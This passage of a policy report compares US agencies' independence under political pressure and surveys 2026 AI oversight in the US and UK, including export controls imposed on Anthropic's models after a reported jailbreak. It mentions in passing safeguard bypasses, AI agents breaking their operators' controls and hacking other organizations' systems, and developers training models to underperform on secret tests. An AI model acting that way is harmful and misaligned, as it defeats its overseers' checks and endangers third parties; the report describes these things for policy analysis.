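The bureau also changed how it treats companies. Salon's *The Trump administration's plan for protecting consumers?* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes how it handled Bilt, whose credit cards customers use to pay rent and mortgages. After Bilt mishandled a transition, the bureau contacted the company informally and announced that it appeared to be "back on track". In July Vought called this a success before Congress. Two weeks later, Bilt customers received mistaken debt collection notices and their credit scores fell. Current and former officials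 told ProPublica that the bureau's earlier methods could have caught the second problem. One company is thin evidence, but the case shows a limit of litigation. A court can order an agency to request its funding, but it would struggle to make the agency investigate companies thoroughly. The head of an AI oversight authority could similarly call a developer, accept its assurances about a dangerous model and report the matter closed.

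A legal limit on temporary appointments made little difference. Vought reached it on 1 August 2026, and his deputy Mark Paoletta, who is also the budget office's general counsel, took over. According to Mondaq's *Deputy Director Paoletta Assumes CFPB Acting Director Role* (2026), the same law lets a deputy serve until the Senate confirms a director. The nominee, Brian Johnson, cleared a Senate committee on a party-line vote in September (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026), but the full Senate has yet to vote.

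The bureau's staff union and the states did the most to slow the damage, because they stood to be harmed and could go to court. The union fought the layoffs. In the funding dispute, 22 attorneys general argued that their own consumer protection work relied on the bureau's data, which included 3 million complaints in 2024, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026). A statute that required an AI authority to share its test results with states might also give them grounds to sue if the testing stopped.

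Others have taken over some of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's work. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) describes a bar association course that teaches private lawyers how to bring cases the bureau has abandoned. Private lawsuits work for consumer finance because a customer charged a hidden fee has a loss and usually a legal claim. People exposed to an untested AI model may have neither until an accident happens.

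### An even party split

Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, to enforce campaign finance law. No more than three of its six commissioners may belong to one party, and most important decisions need four votes. This makes it hard for either party to use the commission against the other, but it also lets either party block a case. When that happens, the commission takes no action and the campaign under suspicion can carry on as before.

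The commission's deadlock rate depends on what counts as a deadlock. Of 451 enforcement cases that the commissioners discussed in closed session and finished between April 2019 and April 2023, 289, or 64%, had at least one split vote, and 64, or 14%, split on every vote except the one to close the file. In *Supplemental Responses*, the three Republican commissioners of the time, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, argue that both figures are too high because they leave out 168 cases that at least four commissioners resolved in a single vote outside those sessions. With those cases included, the figures fall to 47% and 10%. For the year to June 2009, the Congressional Research Service counted deadlocks in about 13% of enforcement cases, always along party lines. The methods differ too much to show whether deadlock has increased.

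How often the commission followed its own lawyers' advice is more informative, and the FEC's *Responses to Questions from the Minority Members* (2025) gives those numbers for cases closed in two fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Investigations recommended | Approved | Early settlement talks recommended | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 4 | 42 | 30 |
| 2024 | 27 | 6 | 35 | 26 |

Over the two years, commissioners approved 73% of the settlement talks that the lawyers recommended when they thought they had enough facts, but only 22% of the investigations that the lawyers recommended to gather more. The lawyers may have been wrong in some cases, but an evenly split AI authority could have the same trouble approving investigations, and its most important work would be looking for dangers that developers have not disclosed.

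Former commissioners disagree about the cause. The Investigative Reporting Workshop quotes two as saying that Republican commissioners "largely refuse to enforce the law against anybody". Nine Republican former commissioners instead blamed the complaints on activists who had not got their way. If the first view is right, the even split has done more to protect politicians of both parties from enforcement than to protect either party from the other.

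Before 2025 the FEC had lost its quorum three times: for six months in 2008, for about nine months in 2019 and 2020, and for about six months later in 2020. *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025) describes the fourth loss. Republican Sean Cooksey resigned on 20 January 2025 to work for Vice President JD Vance, and Trump removed Democrat Ellen Weintraub on 31 January. Republican Allen Dickerson's resignation on 30 April left three commissioners, one short of a quorum, and Republican Trey Trainor left in October. If removal protection had kept Weintraub in office, the commission would have kept its quorum for only five more months, until Trainor left.

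The FEC has not resolved a case or imposed a fine since May 2025. In the previous 12 months, it resolved 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in fines. The backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026). Nearly a third of the cases are close to the five-year limit for legal action, so some of the lost enforcement will be permanent. The staff can still publish campaign finance reports, answer questions and accept complaints. But when two members of Congress asked in July 2026 for help keeping AI chatbots from misinforming voters, a commissioner replied that the agency could not proceed.

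Hostility does not explain all of this. UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* reports that the FEC's staff fell from 356 to 255 between 2010 and 2026, under presidents of both parties, while money raised for federal campaigns rose from $5 billion to an estimated $24 billion. Republican politicians and groups also can't get the answers or enforcement they want.

Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026 but not the Democrat whom Senate Democrats had proposed, as Senator Padilla's office (2026) complained. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved the two on a party-line vote on 1 December. If the full Senate confirms them, the FEC will have two members from each party and need all four votes for any important decision.

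If models are legal by default, a tied vote at an AI authority would let a dangerous model through. If models need approval, a tie would keep a safe model off the market, and either party's members could block a company's product until their demands were met.

### Boards without a quorum or a minority

In just over a year, Trump dismissed or tried to dismiss 20 members with removal protection at 12 boards and commissions, by the Partnership for Public Service's count. The results depended heavily on whether the remaining members could act alone.

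Two boards went several months without the quorum they need to decide cases. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between companies and workers, needs three members and had only two after Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025. Its regional staff could still investigate complaints and run union elections, but nobody could issue the board's final decisions. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, also lost its quorum. This loss was more serious because federal employees could not get the board's ruling on their dismissals while the administration was dismissing them in large numbers.

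Trump removed the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission in May 2025. One of the two Republicans then resigned, leaving acting chairman Peter Feldman with the full authority of a commission designed for five members. Under Feldman, the commission has continued to issue safety standards and reach settlements with companies that failed to report defects. It has also changed its cost-benefit method, lowering the value it places on preventing children's deaths.

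To avoid both paralysis and one-person control, an AI statute could let a lone member or the career staff continue routine tests and publish the results, but require several members to agree before the agency suspends a model or penalizes a developer.

Courts did little to slow the dismissals. Several dismissed members dropped their lawsuits and left, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

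Minority members can read internal documents and publish dissents, even though they can't outvote the majority. This would be especially useful at an AI authority, where outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to notice that testing had stopped. Some minority seats may soon be filled again. On 1 December 2026, a Senate committee voted 24 to 0 to advance a Democrat and a Republican for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Another committee had just approved a similar pair for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, according to The Block's *Senate panel advances Trump's SEC nominees Johnson and Levine* (2026).

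Pairing Republican and Democratic nominees is only a custom. When Democrats boycotted a committee vote on a third Republican for the Federal Communications Commission, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, replied that nothing requires the president to nominate in pairs, according to TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*. From January, a Democratic Senate can refuse to confirm Republicans nominated without a Democrat, but this risks leaving the seats empty.

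In *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, Jamison (2025) considers much of this independence a fiction even before 2025. Jamison notes that Obama's White House pressed the Federal Communications Commission to adopt its internet policy, and that the Federal Trade Commission closely followed the White House's agenda under Biden. Agency leaders often gave up their independence voluntarily. These examples are a good reason not to idealize the older boards, but they concern influence over agencies that were still making decisions, whereas the labor and civil service boards could make none.

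### A body inside the legislature

The president did not control the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recounts that Congress created it in 1972 as its own source of nonpartisan technical analysis and defunded it in 1995. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board.

That balance did not save the office after Republicans won both chambers in November 1994. They wanted to cut federal spending, starting with Congress's own budget. The OTA cost a little over $20 million a year, and some Republicans still resented its skeptical reports on Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, led an attempt to rescue it, but the office closed in September 1995.

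Opponents closed the OTA by leaving its money out of one year's budget. They did not have to repeal the law that created it, which is still in force. In the gridlock models, existing policy survives until enough politicians agree to change it, but an office that depends on annual funding closes unless they agree every year to keep it open.

Nobody outside Congress was well placed to help the OTA. It gave advice and made no binding decisions, so companies did not need its approval and states did not depend on it to enforce their laws. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, lost about a quarter of its budget in the same period but survived, probably in part because many committees relied on its audits. A body that tests AI models for Congress might be safer if several committees needed its results for their regular work, although both parties would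 still have to tolerate those results.

### An agency that stayed effective

The Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that Congress founded in 1974, pays for lawyers to help poor people in civil cases. Trump proposed ending its funding in every budget of his first term. Congress instead raised its annual appropriation from $385 million in 2017 to $465 million in 2021, and Trump signed the bills.

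The corporation passes nearly all of its money to about 130 local organizations that cover every state. Members of Congress from both parties therefore had a local program to defend, and the legal profession lobbied for the corporation. The corporation also sends its budget request directly to Congress, so the White House could not withhold it.

The corporation is an imperfect model for an AI authority, because it hands out money, while a regulator imposes costs on companies that can lobby against it. But an AI authority could borrow part of the design by paying universities and laboratories in many states to carry out its tests. More members of Congress would then have a local reason to protect its budget, and some of the expertise would remain outside Washington if a president removed the headquarters staff.

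## Case report on US federal AI oversight, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the older agencies, the federal testing center has no statute, though it is the nearest thing the United States has to an AI oversight authority. In 2026 it had little influence on the government's most forceful decisions about frontier models. Other officials made those decisions, partly by using laws Congress had written for other purposes and partly by asking companies to cooperate.

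### A testing center without a statute

The Commerce Department founded the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. In August 2024 the institute signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not delay a release or order changes to a model.

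Conservative critics objected in 2024 that the institute lacked legal authority because Congress had never created it. This was a fairly weak argument against the testing itself, since NIST already had statutory authority for measurement research and nobody needs special powers to test a model with its developer's consent. But the critics had identified a real weakness, because a department can rename, redirect or close an office it created on its own initiative.

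Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. In June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes a matching shift in emphasis away from safety. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI and creates no oversight power.

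NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current duties. The center tests models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assesses foreign systems, and is the industry's main point of contact in government. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty is in tension with the testing, because the center has to look for dangers in companies' models while defending the same companies against foreign regulators.

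### Leaders, reports and money

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director, and the White House forced him out four days later. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, attributes his removal to the White House's discovery that he had worked for Anthropic. The Transformer article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes it partly to the administration's antipathy toward the company. A director who used to work for a developer has a possible conflict of interest when testing that developer's models. A published rule on past employment would have dealt with the problem before anyone was hired, and it would have applied equally to people from Anthropic's competitors.

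Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since also served as the center's acting head. The Senate had no say in these changes because the post does not require its confirmation.

The center also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

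The center is still publishing, although some accounts wrongly say it has stopped altogether. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after news of the halt. In October the center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' controls. One of the practices in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is to notify the government. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI.

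The gap therefore seems to be in public assessments of leading American models. One argument for the gap is security, since a detailed report on how well a model can hack might help attackers. But the center could publish a summary and send the details to Congress in classified form. If it does neither, a committee can't easily tell whether the center found nothing, found something and withheld it, or never ran the test.

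The center was short of money before these events. It received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The budget of its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is about eight times as large. Transformer puts it at nearly six times as large because it counts half of a $10 million federal loan, bringing this year's US total to $15 million. Both estimates imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

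The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. The US center may have reported its findings privately, so this is only weak evidence that it found less.

The center's small budget is also poor evidence of hostility. The budget was already small under Biden, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsoring a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs about $100 million a year.

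### Closeness to the president

On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

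The government's restriction of Anthropic's models in June lends some support to the second argument. The center had apparently tested one of the models only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on that model's capabilities, but Transformer concludes that the center's evaluations had little effect. It attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to Trump, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. The center was easy to leave out because it sits deep inside the Commerce Department. The UK institute's chief technology officer, by contrast, also advises the prime minister on AI.

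The main problem with an informal reporting line is that it leaves no public record of what the White House asked for. If the center later dropped a warning about a model, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence or the politics had changed. A formal line to a senior White House official, combined with a duty to publish results and any instructions, would give the center the same access with less risk to its findings.

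### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began because Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military can carry out. That is a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk, a label that can also deter other military contractors from doing business with it.

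A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction to block the designation during the lawsuit. Procurement law gave the judge a standard for judging the decision, because it defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a system. A refusal to accept contract terms is hard to fit into that definition. Anthropic could also sue immediately because it did not have to apply for anything first.

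### The order for voluntary review

In May the White House prepared an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most capable models for government testing. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited company leaders to the signing when Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. Trump canceled the event, saying he did not want a "blocker" on the US lead over China. He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. Resistance delayed the scheme even though it was voluntary and both versions of the order ruled out mandatory licensing.

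The text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether its model meets that threshold.
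4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. It does not name the federal testing center. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency are in charge, while the Commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is consulted.

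Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and federal law, without naming a specific statute. A president needs little more than that to direct agencies and invite companies to cooperate. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose review took longer than 30 days could stop cooperating but could not sue under the order.

Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. According to Axios, as cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they met the deadline, but the administration did not publish the result or announce when companies would start using it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House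 cyber office has since declined to hand over key documents. Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but less so for deadlines, protections for companies' secrets or how officials choose trusted partners.

### The letter that took Fable and Mythos offline

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing them. Ten days later, the government imposed a license requirement on one company under a different law. A developer reading the order for guidance would have had no warning of this requirement. The two acts are still legally compatible, because the disclaimer applies only to that section and the order does not change agencies' existing powers.

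Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5 was a version that the company had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its US offices. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

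The apparent trigger was a report from Amazon. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the concern was that users could get the model to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. A later single-source news report suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this issue with the company.

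If officials believed the jailbreak was serious, they had good reason to hurry. Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and a normal regulation takes months to write. A public explanation might also have taught attackers how to repeat the jailbreak.

Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It described the jailbreak as narrow and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It also said other companies' models could already do what the researcher had demonstrated. One security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research rather than a jailbreak.

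An outsider cannot settle this technical dispute, but the restriction fitted the danger poorly whoever was right. A jailbreak works the same way for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet export law let Commerce restrict access only for foreigners. The models went offline for Americans too because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. A power to require a repair before wider release would have matched the problem better, but Congress has not given anyone that power over frontier models.

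Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain a product. According to Mondaq, Commerce used these provisions in two new ways, by treating a model itself as the controlled item and by treating giving someone access to the model as an export. Reddie asks what counts as an export when the model stays on American servers and users abroad only send it questions.

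Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, is more concerned about future cases than this one. Private letters skip the public comments of normal rulemaking, but each one sets a precedent, and together they can start to work like a rule that nobody has debated. Hoefer notes that this often happens with new technology and is not unique to the Trump administration.

Anthropic had poor options for an appeal. Export regulations let a company ask the under secretary in charge of export controls to reconsider a decision, but Politico reported that this official, Jeffrey Kessler, had joined discussions of the government's response to Mythos. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge agencies in court, so Anthropic would probably have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded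 its powers or violated the Constitution.

Anthropic negotiated, and its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to work with the company on restoring access. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organizations, including American operators of critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. This made some sense on security grounds, because defenders could use Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in power grids and similar systems.

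Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a security review. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Zafar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government still had not told the company why it imposed them. Other developers therefore learned very little about which weaknesses would lead to a shutdown or which repairs would end one.

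### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave the government a preview of GPT-5.6 before its launch. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the Mythos restrictions, OpenAI announced that it would release the new models first to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. It had shared the partners' names with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" until the June order's framework was ready.

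No public order required this, so OpenAI had no decision to appeal. It could in principle have refused, but two weeks earlier Commerce had shown that it could act overnight against a company's most valuable product, and OpenAI would have had to weigh that risk. When an agency has discretionary power, one severe decision can often make its later requests effective, and those requests leave much less of a paper trail.

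The result may still have been sensible. Many safety researchers would recommend something close to it, a short period in which trusted organizations can repair their systems before everyone gets a powerful hacking tool. OpenAI also got a path to full release within weeks, while Anthropic's customers lost access without notice. If the government had published the terms, another company could have planned for the same treatment.

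### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump met the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and they signed a one-page accord. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

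Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented it as a choice to work with companies instead of regulating them. The accord is not backed by a statute, and the administration has not announced how it will check whether the companies comply. The published terms do not appear to stop a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat.

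The accord could have some indirect legal effect. If a company advertises its audits to customers and then doesn't carry them out, the Federal Trade Commission could accuse it of deception. After an accident, the White House could also cite the accord to accuse the companies of breaking their word, and the companies could cite it in reply, saying that the president had approved their approach.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles.

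The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. It is also expected to examine how companies report hacks and other incidents and how the government could respond better under existing law. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027, about a month after the new Congress meets. The report could give Democrats and the White House a starting point for a bill, or recommend that the government continue relying on voluntary promises.

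The president can set up such a group under his authority over executive agencies, but he can't give it power over private companies. The group has issued no binding decisions that a company could appeal. Its members have powers of their own, though, and the most relevant are those of Ferguson, the FTC chairman. The FTC is one of the commissions that Congress tried to protect from presidential control, and Ferguson now helps run a White House initiative.

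### The FTC's subpoenas

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

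The FTC is relying on its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. An investigation is easy to justify because several companies have disclosed that their agents broke into other organizations' systems. The legal standard is public but very general, and it sets no safety requirement for frontier models. A company that objects to a demand can ask the commission to withdraw or narrow it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, so a judge would hear the dispute before the company faced a penalty for refusing.

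Ferguson is investigating companies while helping to coordinate the administration's relations with them, which makes the investigation harder to interpret. A settlement could reflect the evidence or how well the company gets along with the White House. The commission has no Democratic members who could publish a dissent.

### Standards, appeals and the charge of arbitrariness

The table compares the legal footing of these actions.

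| Action in 2026 | Legal basis | Published standard | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic | Procurement law | A statutory definition of supply-chain risk | Federal court, which issued an injunction |
| Order for voluntary review | The president's authority over agencies | None; the threshold is classified | None under the order, but companies can decline to take part |
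| License requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | None for when a model needs a license | Reconsideration within Commerce; narrow review in court |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | None cited; a request | None | None, apart from refusing |
| September accord | None; signed promises | One page of general commitments | Not applicable |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president's authority over agencies | None | No binding decisions so far |
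| FTC subpoenas | Consumer protection law | A general ban on unfair or deceptive practices | The commission, then a court before enforcement |

Five Democratic senators complained in August that the administration's approach was "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a public process based on a statute. They argued that foreign customers, and some American ones, would switch to Chinese models if they thought Washington could cut off an American model without warning. This argument is strong because it does not depend on the administration's motives. Even a president who acted only on good evidence would create this uncertainty by keeping the standard secret.

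The stronger accusation is that the government treats companies according to how much it likes them. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Within six months, the Pentagon called the company a security risk, the White House removed an official who had worked at Anthropic, and the Commerce Department restricted the company's best models.

Commerce's treatment of chips also looks inconsistent with its treatment of models. By 11 May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. A month later it required a license before Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States could use the company's models.

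Some evidence suggests that the government was not targeting Anthropic. It asked OpenAI for a limited release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only developer to face restrictions. The FTC is investigating OpenAI too. Senior officials close to Trump pushed to restore access to Anthropic's models, which they probably would not have done if the aim had been to cripple the company. Decisions about chips also differ from decisions about models, because some officials believe that selling chips to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

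The public record is not enough to show whether officials singled Anthropic out, mainly because there is no published standard to compare its treatment with. From January, Democratic committees will be able to subpoena the testing framework, the evidence behind the June letter and the center's unpublished evaluations of the models. The administration will probably resist, and some of the material is classified. But if the center's tests supported the shutdown, the White House would have a good reason to let at least the intelligence committees see the results.

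## Case reports from the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the UK government, has no founding statute, like the US center. Yet its budget is growing, and in November 2026 the prime minister read its warnings aloud to members of Parliament. The European Union instead wrote its regulator's powers into law. Comparing the three bodies helps separate the effects of an authority's design from those of having friendly politicians in charge.

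### An institute that ministers can rearrange

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee by letter that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In July 2026 a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the institute's home department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). None of these changes needed a vote in Parliament.

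The institute cannot make a company do anything. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a House of Commons committee in October that the institute has no way to stop the release of a model it considers dangerous. The most senior official in the Cabinet Office confirmed that the whole system is voluntary for now.

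Companies have nevertheless cooperated a great deal. The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It also tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release in 2026. A member of the House of Lords said in a debate (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model regardless. The minister did not dispute this. Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws first, but the institute could not have required it to.

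Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year. The government announced another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of funding at the current rate. The institute employs over a hundred technical experts, according to AI minister Narayan's 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

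### The missing AI law

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* notes that Kyle had also proposed a legal duty for companies to share their test results. Labour won a large majority, and its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, mentioned the idea. But the May 2026 speech listed 37 bills and included no plans for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

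Gridlock can't explain this, because a British government with a large majority can usually pass the bills it wants. Ministers' stated reason, which Lloyd (2025) gave the House of Lords in *AI Security Institute*, was that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. This reason is weaker for frontier models, which can cause harm during testing, before any hospital or bank uses them.

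Pressure for a law has since grown. At the October hearing, Anthropic and OpenAI said that some rules should be mandatory, while Google DeepMind and Meta declined to support that position. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment.

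The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Like Peterson's remedies for abuse, this arrangement separates the people who evaluate from the people who act. It might also keep companies willing to talk openly with the institute's testers. But a hostile minister could still declare almost any risk acceptable.

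The government has so far offered less. It is considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses under a cybersecurity bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). After a hearing on 30 November, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said Burnham had asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations.

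### What a new government could change without a vote

A future prime minister could replace the institute's director, narrow its work, stop its publications or close it, all without asking Parliament. Parliament approves spending by department, so ministers could also cut the institute's funding without a separate vote.

A founding statute would protect the institute less than a similar law would protect a US authority, because a British government with a Commons majority can repeal a law much more easily. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year. The statute would mainly help by giving the institute the power to compel companies and by requiring ministers to defend any repeal in public.

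Ministers can also damage the institute without meaning to. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganize departments at random. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complains in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting. The committee had asked in July, the month of the move, which may have contributed to the delay.

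### Dependence on Washington

In September 2026 the institute lost access to some new American models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model. According to anonymous sources cited in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The institute confirmed that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

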